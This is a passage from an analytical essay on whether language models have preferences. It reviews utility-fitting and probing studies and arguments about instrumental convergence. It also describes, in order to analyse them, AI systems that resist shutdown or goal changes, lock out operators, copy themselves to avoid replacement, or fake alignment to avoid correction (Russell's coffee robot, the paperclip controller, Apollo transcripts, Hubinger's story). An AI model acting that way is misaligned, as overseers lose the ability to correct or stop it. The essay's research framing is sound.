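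First controller: coated 60; plain 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 90 = 55  
Second controller: coated 2/3 × 30 + 1/3 × 60 = 40; plain 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 90 = 36.7

The second controller's totals are always two-thirds of the first's, so the two make the same choices even though they differ in both beliefs and values. Since nobody thinks beliefs are independent of intelligence, Taylor doubts that values are. She considers this argument weaker than her argument that agents' beliefs and values tend to become more consistent as the agents grow more intelligent. The controller example mainly shows, as Alice's poker hand did, that we cannot separate an agent's beliefs from its values by observing its behaviour. But she fairly points out that the story about the aliens uses the same trick, replacing a strange value with a strange belief about who will pay.

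If Taylor is right, researchers may never find a component of an advanced AI that holds only its goal. That would make it harder to ask whether the goal is a preference, but a mixture of beliefs and aims isn't more clearly an evaluation than a separate scoring line is.

### Land's will to think

The philosopher Nick Land goes further than Taylor and argues that intelligence has a goal of its own, which is more intelligence. He starts from the aims that Omohundro expected almost any advanced AI to have, including self-preservation, efficiency and acquiring resources. Land thinks these are the only ends, whereas orthodox theorists treat them as means to some other end. Pollack quotes Land's reason in *Of Machines and Monkeys*: "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value."

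That may be true, but it doesn't support his conclusion. Hypertrophy here is the overgrowth of means into things people value for their own sake, and these include friendship and sweet food as well as understanding. If evolution turned all of these into ends, we have no reason to expect intelligence to be the only end left. Pollack also points out that if nature supplies no higher purpose, he is free to choose any goal, including the health and happiness of human societies.

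Land's more interesting argument, which Taylor describes in *Book review Xenosystems*, adapts a thought experiment common in discussions of orthogonality. In the usual version, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he opposes killing. Land proposes a pill that would vastly increase Gandhi's intelligence but might change his values in ways he cannot predict. To refuse it, Gandhi would have to trust some other guide to doing right more than he trusts intelligence. Land adds that anyone who agrees to think the question over has already sided with thinking.

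But Gandhi can spend an evening thinking about the pill without accepting that more thinking is worth any sacrifice. People use thought to decide when to stop thinking, for example when dinner is burning. Taylor is sympathetic to Land and inclined to take the pill, but she does not think he has shown that a paperclip maximiser is impossible. She expects it and a friendly AI to agree about much for perhaps a million years, since both would want energy and computers, and to disagree later about what to build with them. Until then, an observer might wrongly conclude that both machines wanted only more intelligence.

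### Would narrow goals lose the competition?

Land also asks which minds would win, those that put thinking first or those that don't. This moves the debate from what is possible to what is likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people worried about AI often treat the possibility of an unfriendly AI as if it made one likely.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a forum essay from April 2026, concedes that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible and that intelligence doesn't bring human morality with it. But it argues that such a machine would probably lose to its competitors. Each time its understanding of physics improved, the maximiser would have to work out again how the human-scale idea of bent wire corresponded to what exists. A rival that valued intelligence and keeping its options open for their own sake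 wouldn't have to do this. If the extra work reduced the maximiser's resources relative to its rival's by 1% in each round of growth, it would have only 37% as much after 100 rounds (0.99¹⁰⁰).

The size of that disadvantage matters a lot, but the essay doesn't estimate it. A paperclip maximiser could spend the first 99 rounds gathering resources and work out what a paperclip is at the end. Arbital makes a similar reply to people who expect curious agents to do better, since a sufficiently capable maximiser would see that research leads to more paperclips and would do it. The rival has translation problems too, because "more intelligence" is hardly a clearer concept than "more paperclips".

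To its credit, the essay lists findings that would count against it:

- increasingly capable models keep their literal training targets when their picture of the world changes;
- systems that modify themselves protect arbitrary goals and do not drift towards keeping more options open;
- agents that pursue intelligence routinely lose to agents with narrow targets in complex environments;
- reflection does not tend to unsettle narrow goals in people or AIs;
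- one system takes control and fixes a narrow goal before competition can have any effect.

The essay treats the last of these as the central difficulty. It argues that permanent control would still require a great deal of intelligence, because the system would have to repair itself, police its descendants and anticipate new threats. That explains why the system would need intelligence, but not why it would come to value intelligence for its own sake, especially once it had no rivals left.

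One commenter objected that ants are enormously successful without being clever, and that huge numbers of simple, quickly copied programs might outcompete a few very intelligent ones. Someone replied that ants are not competing with humans for control of the future, and that humans could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt. Another commenter found it hard to make the prediction concrete enough to bet on, which is also true of most predictions on the list.

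Even if the essay is right, competition selects for what systems do, not what they prefer. Bacteria that survive antibiotics descend from bacteria that happened to resist them, and few people would say that bacteria prefer survival. The winners of a contest between AIs might similarly keep expanding their intelligence without valuing it above everything else.

### Gathering power just in case

*Alignment is not intelligent*, another forum post, tries to derive a goal from having none. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

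1. An intelligence has no preference now, but it may have one later.
2. It can't know what that preference will be.
3. It should therefore choose actions that prepare it for as many preferences as possible.
4. Power is useful for almost any preference, so it should gather power.

If this worked, a machine without preferences would be dangerous for much the same reason as a paperclip maximiser. But step 3 already contains a preference. Suppose the machine may acquire any of 100 goals, all equally likely. If it does nothing it will be able to satisfy 10 of them, and if it gathers power it will be able to satisfy 90. A machine with no preference gives every outcome the same number, say 0:

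Gathering power: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 = 0  
Doing nothing: 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0

Gathering power scores higher than the alternative only if the machine already values satisfying its later goal more than failing to. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, gathering power scores 0.9 and the alternative scores 0.1. Such a machine already wants its future self to achieve its goal.

A commenter gave essentially this reply, saying that what looks like caring about a future goal is really a current goal. The commenter imagined a kind person with a 1% chance of inheriting a disorder that would make him enjoy torturing the people he now helps. He would not keep notes on their weaknesses for later use, and might well warn them about himself. By contrast, someone who hates chocolate but knows he will love it tomorrow may buy some today, because he already wants to enjoy himself.

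The poster answered with the example of an agent whose goal is to make cups until New Year's Eve, when its goal will change to making paperclips. Its only possible action is to start a paperclip factory, which takes six hours to begin production. The poster thought that an intelligent agent would prepare for the change. According to the commenter, the agent wouldn't care when it started the factory, since every starting time leads to the same number of cups. If its code broke ties at random, it would start the factory at a random time.

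The poster's better example is a traveller who finds a mysterious object and puts it in his backpack in case it proves useful. This is sensible, but the traveller already wants to be safe and comfortable. He is unsure only whether the object will help, so he is not a model for an agent that wants nothing.

The post also reports that Anthropic's language model Claude eventually accepted the argument. Claude had at first objected, correctly, that a system without goals has no reason to care about its future preferences. The poster replied that the goal arises from uncertainty about the future, but uncertainty gives someone a reason to prepare only if some outcome already matters to them.

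A machine without preferences could still be unsafe, even though the argument fails. If all its options score the same, something else must determine what it does, such as a tie-breaking rule or a habit left over from training. If a developer chose "keep the most options open" as the tie-breaker, the machine would gather power.

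## Whether language models have preferences

Most of the machines in these arguments are imaginary, but anyone can ask a real language model which of two options it prefers. Current models answer consistently enough for researchers to fit utility functions to their choices. A good fit might reflect only a consistent direction in the answers. It might also come from a state inside the model that causes the choices, or from a stance (the model's own evaluation of the options), and each of these three claims needs separate evidence.

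### Fitting utilities to choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes and asked which implied state of the world they would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The 500 outcomes included receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's and a 10% fall in global poverty. For each pair they used, the researchers asked a model twenty times, ten times in each order, and recorded how often it chose each outcome.

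A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so no fixed set of numbers would fit its answers exactly. Mazeika and colleagues therefore used a random utility model, in which the utility of each outcome varies from one choice to the next around a mean μ, with variance σ². If the variation follows a normal curve, the chance of choosing x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

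Φ gives the share of a standard normal curve that lies below a value. Suppose the kayak has a mean of 1 and a coffee mug has a mean of 0, both with a variance of 1:

P(kayak over mug) = Φ(1 / √2) = Φ(0.71) = 0.76

The model should then choose the kayak 76% of the time. If both variances were 0.1, it would choose the kayak about 99% of the time, but these steadier choices would not show that the kayak mattered more to it. Doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves every probability unchanged, so the size of these numbers means as little as the size of Ana's numbers.

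The researchers fitted the utilities to 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs and then used them to predict a model's choices in other pairs. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, 92.0% of the predictions were right, compared with 50.3% for a simulated respondent that answered at random. The fit was better for more capable models, with a correlation of 0.76 between accuracy and scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples showed circular preferences like the pizza diner's. More capable models also valued gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100, closer to their expected utility.

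These results are good evidence of a consistent direction, and they rule out random answering. But forced choices can produce a consistent ranking without any preference. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses them to compare American cities by population and atoms by half-life, as well as jokes and moral dilemmas. A model that knew every population would rank the cities perfectly even if it had no preference among them. Likewise, a model might rank a fall in poverty above a kayak because it has learned that people consider the fall in poverty better. In the same paper, several orderings predict a model's choices better than one, so a single fitted utility function may blend different ways of answering.

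Mazeika and colleagues have some evidence from outside the A-or-B format. When they asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. They also calculated exchange rates from choices between different numbers of lives. By these rates, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny such a ranking when asked directly.

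They then tried to change the fitted utilities. They used language models to simulate an assembly of citizens with profiles drawn from US census data, and trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to match the assembly's choices. Its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6% on test questions. On the open questions, it chose the option with its highest utility 30.0% of the time, down from 36.6%. The training changed how the model answers questions about preferences and visibly reduced the political bias in those answers. This could be because its values changed or because it learned a new habit of answering.

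### Order, wording and context

A model that always answers "A" has a strong habit but no preference between the outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues present each pair equally often in both orders, so such a model chooses each outcome ten times in twenty and is scored as indifferent. Averaging over the two orders keeps the habit from looking like a preference for one outcome, but it also hides how often the order determined the answer.

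The order in which options are presented strongly affects some models' choices. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, tested 20 models and found that the more capable ones made fewer circular choices between questions to answer (a correlation of −0.67). When they left out models with at least a 76% chance of favouring one position, the correlation was −0.60 across the remaining 14. For choices between work tasks it was only −0.25 across 13 models, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered figures, because a model that chooses in circles is incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable for testing whether a utility function fits a model's choices, but a habit of picking the first option is noise when the question is what the model prefers.

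*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models on choices between short-term and long-term options. Changing the option labels from a and b to x and y had almost no effect on most models at some time horizons, but more at others. Reversing the order of the options had the most effect at particular horizons, which were 20 to 50 years for the Claude models. When the same choice appeared in eight different scenarios, the rate of choosing the long-term option varied by more than 20 percentage points for some models and barely changed for others.

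Mazeika and colleagues repeated their questions to GPT-4o and a smaller version of it in seven languages, with typing errors, with new labels and in the middle of long software logs. The resulting utilities correlated strongly across these changes, so they are unlikely to have come from one odd prompt, at least in those two models. Sensitivity to the scenario also doesn't prove that a preference is absent. People's choices between medical programmes change when someone describes the same results as lives saved or as deaths, but few would conclude that people have no preferences about survival.

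*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) sets conditions that choices must meet before anyone interprets them as stable preferences. For example, if labels A and B stand for the same option, each should receive half the probability. A model that gives A 80% favors the letter or its position. If a model met all the conditions, a consistent direction in its choices would be more credible evidence of a preference, but the model might still only be reproducing what it has learned about people's preferences.

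### What models say and what they choose

Asking a model about its preferences is even less reliable. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked four systems, including two versions of GPT-5, how likely a patient was to have a condition. Separately, they asked each system to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. They used the two sets of answers to estimate how heavily each system weighed each kind of mistake.

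Suppose a missed illness costs four times as much as a false alarm and nobody can defer. If p is the probability of illness, it is better to diagnose the illness when:

4 × p > 1 × (1 − p), or p > 0.2

A system that does this but claims to treat both mistakes as equally bad has misdescribed its own rule, because weighting them equally would put the threshold at 50%. Yamin and colleagues found that the systems' decisions were fairly but not perfectly consistent. All the systems struggled to describe the relative weight their decisions gave the two mistakes, and to change that weight when a prompt told them to. Asking for the probabilities separately helps with the problem of Alice's poker hand, where different beliefs could explain the same call, but only if the system uses the probabilities it reports. The relative weight describes the direction of a system's decisions, and the poor self-reports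 are a reason not to treat what a model says about itself as evidence of a stance.

Other comparisons give similar results. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment when answering questionnaires than their choices in strategic games implied. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compared models' general principles with their choices in specific cases. Wang and colleagues object that these cases were hypothetical too. For example, a model might endorse sacrificing one person to save five and then decline to divert an imaginary trolley, but neither answer has consequences.

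### Would a model work for what it ranks highly?

We might expect a student to try harder for a prize she prefers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models do the same. They first fitted utilities to seven models' choices about religions, animal species, countries and political policies. These utilities predicted 94.4% of new choices on average.

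Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. According to the prompt, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the work was selected as the best. One version of the prompt named an outcome the model had ranked high, and the other named one it had ranked low. Other language models judged pairs of texts without knowing which outcome went with which text. The table shows how often they preferred the text written for the high-ranked outcome, leaving out ties.

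| Versions compared | Judges preferred the first | Combinations of model and task with a clear effect |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| With or without a call for great effort | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |

The call for effort shows that the models could write better and that the judges would notice. Offering a high-ranked outcome also produced no better writing than offering none. This counts against the explanation that the models, like a conscientious writer, did their best for any good cause, even one they ranked second.

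A stronger reply is that some consequences did affect the writing. When the prize would fund something harmful, the judges preferred the resulting text to one written with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time. Training against harmful requests could explain this without any wider preference. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' persistence in a task leading to a donation depends on who receives the donation, which is harder to explain this way. A ranking can therefore influence effort in some settings. But Zhou and Ackerman's result shows that a ranking from forced choices doesn't by itself predict how hard a model will work, so such a ranking is weak evidence of a motive.

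### Doing the chosen task

Wang and colleagues gave the choice a consequence by making each model begin the task it picked. In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as ten or twenty items. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting numbers to Roman numerals, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors. When output length was the same, models usually chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones. This difference was larger in more capable models, with a correlation of 0.83 among the nine that always reason before answering and a less certain 0.58 among the nine that did not.

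A wish to write less can't explain this tendency, since it would apply equally to metaphors. Training models to be useful isn't an obvious cause either, because users want them to do tedious work. The tendency may come from the vast amount of human writing that models learn from, in which people complain about chores. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether it did, because they had no versions from before assistant training to compare.

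In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. They avoided questions whose honest answer the user would not want to hear. Their favourites were usually what Wang and colleagues called "leisure" questions, which the researchers had constructed by working backwards from what models wrote when free to write anything. The models' choices therefore matched what they already tended to write, but this might only show that models produce some kinds of text more readily than others.

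Making a model do the task is a better test than asking a purely hypothetical question, but the model may not give anything up. A person who chooses two hours of sorting over one loses an hour. To say that the model loses something too, we would need to know that it already preferred doing something else. A clearer test would require the model to give something up, such as points in a game. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment by Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck in which a model tries to earn points but faces a penalty, such as being shut down, if it earns the maximum. If a model gave up more points to avoid outcomes it ranked lower, its ranking would predict more than which of two letters it picks.

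Anthropic has made similar measurements of its own models. Daily Nous (2025) quotes a summary of the company's report on Claude 4, which describes consistent behavioural preferences across several kinds of experiment. Claude avoided tasks that could contribute to real harm and favoured creative, helpful and philosophical interactions. According to Wang and colleagues, Anthropic's later reports on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos also measure choices between tasks, and the three reports cover how harmless, helpful, difficult and urgent a task is and how much agency it gives the model. Agreement between several methods is evidence of a consistent direction in Claude's choices. But Anthropic trains Claude to be helpful and avoid harm, so a well-trained habit would produce the same choices.

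### A cause inside the model

The studies so far observe answers and actions. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for an internal state that produces the choices. They had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B choose between pairs of tasks, and fitted a utility for each task to those choices. They then trained a linear probe, which predicts a task's utility from a weighted sum of the numbers inside the model as it reads the task. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at about 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen.

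A probe can succeed by detecting something that doesn't influence the choice. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) gives an example from another setting, where a model receives conflicting instructions. Adding one internal direction raised the success rate from 0.13 to 0.53, while adding the direction that best separated the cases raised it only to 0.16. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) similarly reports that directions suited to probing steer models only weakly.

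Gilg and colleagues therefore changed Gemma's internal numbers directly, adding the probe's direction while the model processed one task and subtracting it while the model processed the other. The chance of Gemma choosing a given task ranged from about 1% to about 99%, depending on the sign and strength of the change. A random direction of the same size had no effect. This is strong evidence that the probe's direction affects Gemma's choices. For Qwen, the probe's success shows only that the information is present.

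Gilg and colleagues call the state an evaluative representation, meaning that it represents how favourable something is to the model in its present context. They compared the probe's scores for harmful tasks and harmless tasks on the same topics. The probe normally scored the harmful tasks 4.52 points lower, but it scored them 1.15 points higher when Gemma was instructed to play an evil character. A separate program that encoded only the conversation's text did not show this reversal, which makes it less likely that the probe was just recognising harmful words.

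An evaluative representation in this sense may not amount to a stance. A thermostat's setting also controls what the thermostat does, and it need not be something the thermostat endorses. Gemma's state is more interesting because it covers many kinds of task and responds to context. But it also distinguishes true statements from false ones, so it may represent something broader than liking, such as whether a response suits the character the model is playing. Gilg and colleagues reply that steering can make the model choose a task that goes against its character's instructions, which would be surprising if the state only tracked compliance with those instructions.

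### Character, habit or attitude

Some philosophers, called interpretationists, think we don't need to find a special state at all. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) begins with the view that language models only pass on human writing, as a library or a photocopier does. This view has difficulty explaining how a model can invent a new name and use it to refer to a new thing. A person does this by intending to, and interpretationists can say that a model does too, if attributing that intention to it explains its behaviour well. On their view, the model doesn't have to be conscious or particularly intelligent.

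On this view, the random utility model seems to provide some initial evidence that language models have preferences. If supposing that a language model prefers less poverty to a kayak explains most of what it does, it has that preference. In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) notes that we would assume people who gave similar replies wanted to be cooperative, and asks whether the same is true of language models. A wish to respond cooperatively could explain the forced choices without any wish for less poverty. It would also explain why a call for effort improved the essays but a favourite cause did not.

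Other philosophers require more. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine a model's internal representations as well as its dispositions to act. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* denies that models can plausibly have the kinds of intentions their words would need to mean anything. If that is correct, a model that answers "B" has not told anyone what it prefers, though its answer might still help predict what it does next.

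A model's choices in these experiments have at least three possible explanations. The preferences may belong to a character the model is playing. An actor playing Romeo drinks poison on stage without wanting to die, and a model may choose harmless tasks because the assistant it is playing would. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), which infers what models would pay for things from their choices, cites several studies in which assigning a model a persona substantially changed the preferences it expressed. Alternatively, training may have given the model a habit of answering questions about preferences in a certain way, with little effect on what it does elsewhere. Or the model may have a stable attitude that shapes what it does in many settings.

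Gilg and colleagues have evidence about the first reading. A probe trained on the normal assistant also predicted the choices of other characters, including the evil one, at a modest correlation of 0.24, even though the evil character's preferences ran slightly opposite to the assistant's. Steering the model along the probe's direction changed the choices of all six characters they tested. They found no clear sign of a common set of preferences behind the characters. These results suggest that the characters share machinery but use it for different ends, which counts against a single hidden agent with its own preferences. But a model that almost always plays the same assistant might still have preferences stable enough to satisfy an interpretationist.

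The table gives the results that each reading would lead us to expect.

| Change | Played character | Habit of answering | Stable attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assign a different character | Choices follow the new character | Choices change only if the prompt cues different answers | The model's own ranking still shows |
| Replace the question with real work | Effort follows what the character cares about | The ranking has little effect | The ranking affects effort |
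| Attach a price to the favoured option | The model pays what the character would | Payments show no steady relation to the ranking | The model pays more for what it ranks higher |
| Alter the internal state | The active character's choices change | Only answers about preferences change | Choices, effort and plans change together |

An interpretationist would accept that a model has preferences if it passed every test for a stable attitude. Someone who thinks a preference requires pleasure would still want evidence that the model feels something, which none of these tests provides.

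Researchers could separate habit from motive by combining two existing experiments. They could have Gemma write an essay for a sponsor's prize, and raise or lower the internal preference signal while it reads what the prize will fund. To check that the signal does not simply improve its writing, they would also apply it while Gemma reads an irrelevant sentence of the same length. If the essay improved only when the signal was applied to the prize description, the state that governs Gemma's choices would also be affecting its effort. If the essay stayed the same while its A-or-B answers reversed, habit would be the better explanation. Repeating the experiment with Gemma playing another character would show whether the motive, if there was one, belonged only to the assistant character.

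## What follows for alignment theory

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend, but they don't know whether those systems prefer anything. Some writers find it reassuring that the systems might not, because a machine that wants nothing seems unlikely to threaten anyone. Others look for designs that would be safe whatever the machine wants, if it wants anything.

### Machines that want nothing

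The philosopher John Searle took the reassuring view in *What Your Computer Can't Know*, his 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He wrote that superintelligent computers would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". His reasoning was roughly as follows:

1. The supposed danger is that computers will set out to destroy us from motives of their own.
2. Real motives require consciousness.
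3. Computers are not conscious, although people can design them to behave as if they had a psychology.
4. So the danger is not real.

Searle anticipated the objection that behaviour might be enough. He accepted that people needn't care whether a computer that flies an aeroplane is conscious, but he thought a malicious machine was different because its malice would have to be real.

That may be true of malice, but Bostrom did not assume malice. He wrote in a footnote that whether a machine could have "true intentionality", meaning thoughts that are really about something, seemed irrelevant to his concerns. Step 1 therefore describes a danger he was not warning about.

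Searle denied that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov, literally played chess, because it was not conscious of the game. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses the same example against him. MIRI imagines a person trapped on a giant chessboard while Deep Blue steers a robotic knight that can crush them. This person needs to know which outcomes Deep Blue promotes and how well it promotes them, but not whether it really plays chess. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom a commenter quotes in the forum discussion *Searle vs Bostrom* (2022), similarly argues that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were truly intelligent.

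Searle also allowed that a conscious person could program robots to kill every human in sight, so he accepted that machines without motives can kill. He doubted only that they would do so without someone intending it. But software often does things nobody intended. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital made millions of trades in 45 minutes and cost the firm $440 million. One firm's loss is little evidence about the probability of a catastrophe, but it shows that a machine can cause unintended harm without having a motive.

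In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador gave a different reason for optimism. They argued that intelligence supplies the means to a goal but not the goal itself, which is close to the orthogonality thesis. Animals want to survive because natural selection gave them that instinct, and some also seek dominance. Orangutans are among the most intelligent animals, but they live largely alone, and the females do not seek dominance. AI systems have not gone through natural selection, so LeCun and Zador expected them to serve whatever goals people set.

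In *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry (2026) compares AI development to the domestication of animals. Developers decide which systems to copy and build on, and they favour friendly and obedient ones. Boudry is responding to Dan Hendrycks, who believes that competition between developers already exposes AI systems to something like natural selection.

These are good reasons not to expect an AI to have a survival instinct, but a machine could have a reason to keep running without one. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made this point in an online exchange about the article, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that would disable the person. If the coffee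 is worth 1 and the chance of being switched off is 5%, the robot's expected rewards are:

Leave the person alone: 0.95 × 1 = 0.95  
Disable the person: 1 × 1 = 1

The best policy is to press the button. Russell noted that the robot needs "no hatred, no desire for power, no built-in emotions" to press it.

LeCun replied that the robot has no reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee, and that no sensible designer would leave out safeguards, just as no one would build a car without brakes. A penalty of 10 for disabling someone would lower the value of pressing the button to −9. Zador added that attacking people would be risky for the robot because they would fight back, and that a robot powerful enough to withstand this could protect its off switch with a force field instead. Russell pointed out that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes safety researchers are trying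 to avoid. A penalty for disabling people wouldn't apply to the force field, so the designers would have to anticipate that too.

The two also disagreed about Facebook, where LeCun worked. He said that the company had stopped maximising clicks years earlier, and that this showed people can correct a bad objective. Russell thought it proved his own point, since Facebook had given a very powerful system the wrong objective. Bengio, who also took part, thought the disagreement was about whether people can fix such mismatches reliably enough. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, whereas Russell would not accept even a 0.1% risk to humanity.

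Alex Turner complains in *Review of debate on instrumental convergence* that the participants should have debated how likely it is that seeking power is the best policy, or that training produces this behaviour, given the objectives an AI is likely to have. This criticism is fair. Russell's robot shows that the behaviour is possible without an instinct, and LeCun's penalty shows that designers can prevent a particular case of it, but we can't infer from either how often it will happen.

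Reports of real systems trying to survive need careful reading. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton told an audience in 2025 that a chatbot facing replacement had copied itself to another server, and that it really didn't want to be shut down. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) traces the story to transcripts from Apollo Research, though Hinton said he had relied on a report by Anthropic. Apollo's testers had told the chatbot to promote renewable energy "at all cost" and had said that nothing else mattered. The transcripts are poor evidence that the chatbot wanted to live, but they fit Russell's explanation that a machine tries to stay on because it has a task to finish.

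The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that intelligent people don't try to acquire the world's resources before they go to fetch coffee. But people want many things besides coffee, and those wants restrain them. Mitchell conceded that an AI with access to someone's bank account could do catastrophic harm even if it was only playing a role.

### Protecting a goal without caring about it

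A machine can also have a reason to protect its goal. Suppose the owner of the paperclip factory plans to replace the controller's utility function with one for staples. The controller expects to make 1,000 more paperclips if she leaves its utility function alone, but only 10 if she replaces it. It could lock her out of the system, but it would make 50 fewer paperclips because of the disruption.

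Resist: 1,000 − 50 = 950  
Allow the change: 10

The controller resists because it scores both futures with its current function. The staples function would score them differently, but it plays no part in the decision. The calculation doesn't require the controller to regard paperclips as good or to fear losing its goal.

Now suppose the controller counts only the paperclips it will make today. It will make 5, or 4 if it locks the owner out, and she will not change its function until tonight.

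Resist: 5 − 1 = 4  
Allow the change: 5

This controller lets her replace its function. But if it also counted tomorrow's 5 paperclips, which it would lose after the change, resisting would score 9 and allowing the change would still score 5. How far ahead the controller plans therefore determines whether it resists, and we can predict what it will do without knowing whether it has a stance.

Restricting how far ahead a system plans would therefore be one way to make it easier to correct. However, a controller that plans only for today would not order wire for next week, and would be of little use for the long projects Soares has in mind.

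The forum essay *Two Tales of AI Takeover* argues that a system can have short-lived goals and still be good at long tasks. An assistant might set reminders and arrange travel to get its user to a meeting next Thursday, then turn to a scientific question and forget about the meeting. Each goal reaches beyond the conversation in which the user set it, but the assistant has no goal that lasts from one task to the next. The essay distinguishes two claims that are easy to confuse:

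- For every task, there is some outcome that the system pursues.
- There is some outcome that the system pursues in every task.

Usefulness requires only the first of these, but the essay argues that the best-known stories of AI takeover depend on the second. In one, which the AI researcher Evan Hubinger has defended in most detail, a model acquires a lasting goal during training and pretends to share its developers' aims so that they won't change it. Hubinger points out that many different goals would give a model a reason to pretend, whereas only a few would make it genuinely aligned. The essay objects that this count matters only if training tends to produce lasting goals at all. Quintin Pope parodied such arguments by counting the ways an image generator could secretly draw a llama and erase it before drawing what the user asked for. There are many such ways, but nobody expects image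 generators to do this.

Even a system with a lasting goal might not protect it. Protecting the goal would usually help the system achieve it, but that is only one consideration. The essay compares the system to a man who wants money and so has some reason to rob a poorly guarded bank, but won't if he cares more about other things. A sprinter may want a gold medal and still refuse to poison her rivals, even if nobody would find out. A controller that scored paperclips at 1 point each and deceiving its owner at −10,000 would not secretly lock her out to gain 950 paperclips. The essay suggests that a model trained to be helpful and honest might treat all its particular goals this way.

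One commenter doubted that short goals would make a powerful AI safe, because a system that can hack computers might prolong its task indefinitely, or spend the first half of it building a second AI without the same limits. The commenter also imagined a typo in a prompt turning one copy of a model into a paperclip maximiser, which hacks other computers and gives the same faulty prompt to more copies. The prompt would persist even though no goal is stored in the model itself. The essay's argument therefore gives reason to think takeover is less likely, but does not rule it out.

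Researchers have begun to study resistance to shutdown in existing models. According to a 2026 paper by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, cited in *ShutdownMod* (2026), unfinished tasks cause some leading language models to resist shutdown. This is more consistent with models protecting a task than with a survival instinct. Alternatively, the models may have misunderstood what the testers wanted. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, cited in *Instrumental Choices* (2026), asked whether such behaviour shows self-preservation or just ambiguous instructions.

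### Agents that do not mind when they stop

Thornley, who argued that an agent can have incomplete preferences without exposing itself to sure losses, wants to use such preferences to make shutdown safe. His proposal concerns trajectories, which are possible histories of the agent that end when someone shuts it down. Its central condition, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), is that the agent has many preferences between trajectories of the same length and none between trajectories of different lengths.

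A paperclip maker that satisfied POST would prefer a one-day history with 5 paperclips to a one-day history with 4. But it would have no preference between either of these and a two-day history, even one with a million paperclips. Like Maya's attitude to hiking and sailing, this is a gap in its preferences and not indifference.

Thornley defines "preference" by behaviour. An agent prefers one option if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. He doesn't claim this is the word's ordinary meaning, but says that only behaviour matters for making agents allow shutdown. His proposal therefore tries to shape which outcomes an agent pushes towards, without settling whether it has a stance.

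It might seem that such an agent would toss a coin to decide whether to resist shutdown. But outside simple games, an agent can rarely be certain when it will stop. Resisting only changes the probabilities, so the choice is between two lotteries over the same possible lengths. One of Thornley's examples has these numbers:

| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of stopping early | 90% | 10% |
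| Chance of stopping late | 10% | 90% |
| Paperclips if it stops early | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips if it stops late | 3 | 2 |

An ordinary maximiser resists:

Allow: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2  
Resist: 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8

Thornley's proposed agent compares its options separately for each possible length of its history. If it stops early, allowing shutdown gives it 1 paperclip instead of 0, and if it stops late, 3 instead of 2. Resisting leaves it one paperclip short either way and only makes a longer history more likely. The agent doesn't prefer a longer history, so it allows shutdown. Thornley compares it to a customer whose free ice cream flavour is decided by the spin of a wheel. If she has no preference between the flavours, she won't bribe the seller to make one more likely. He calls this unwillingness to give something up to change the odds neutrality, and derives it from POST and some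 further assumptions about competent agents.

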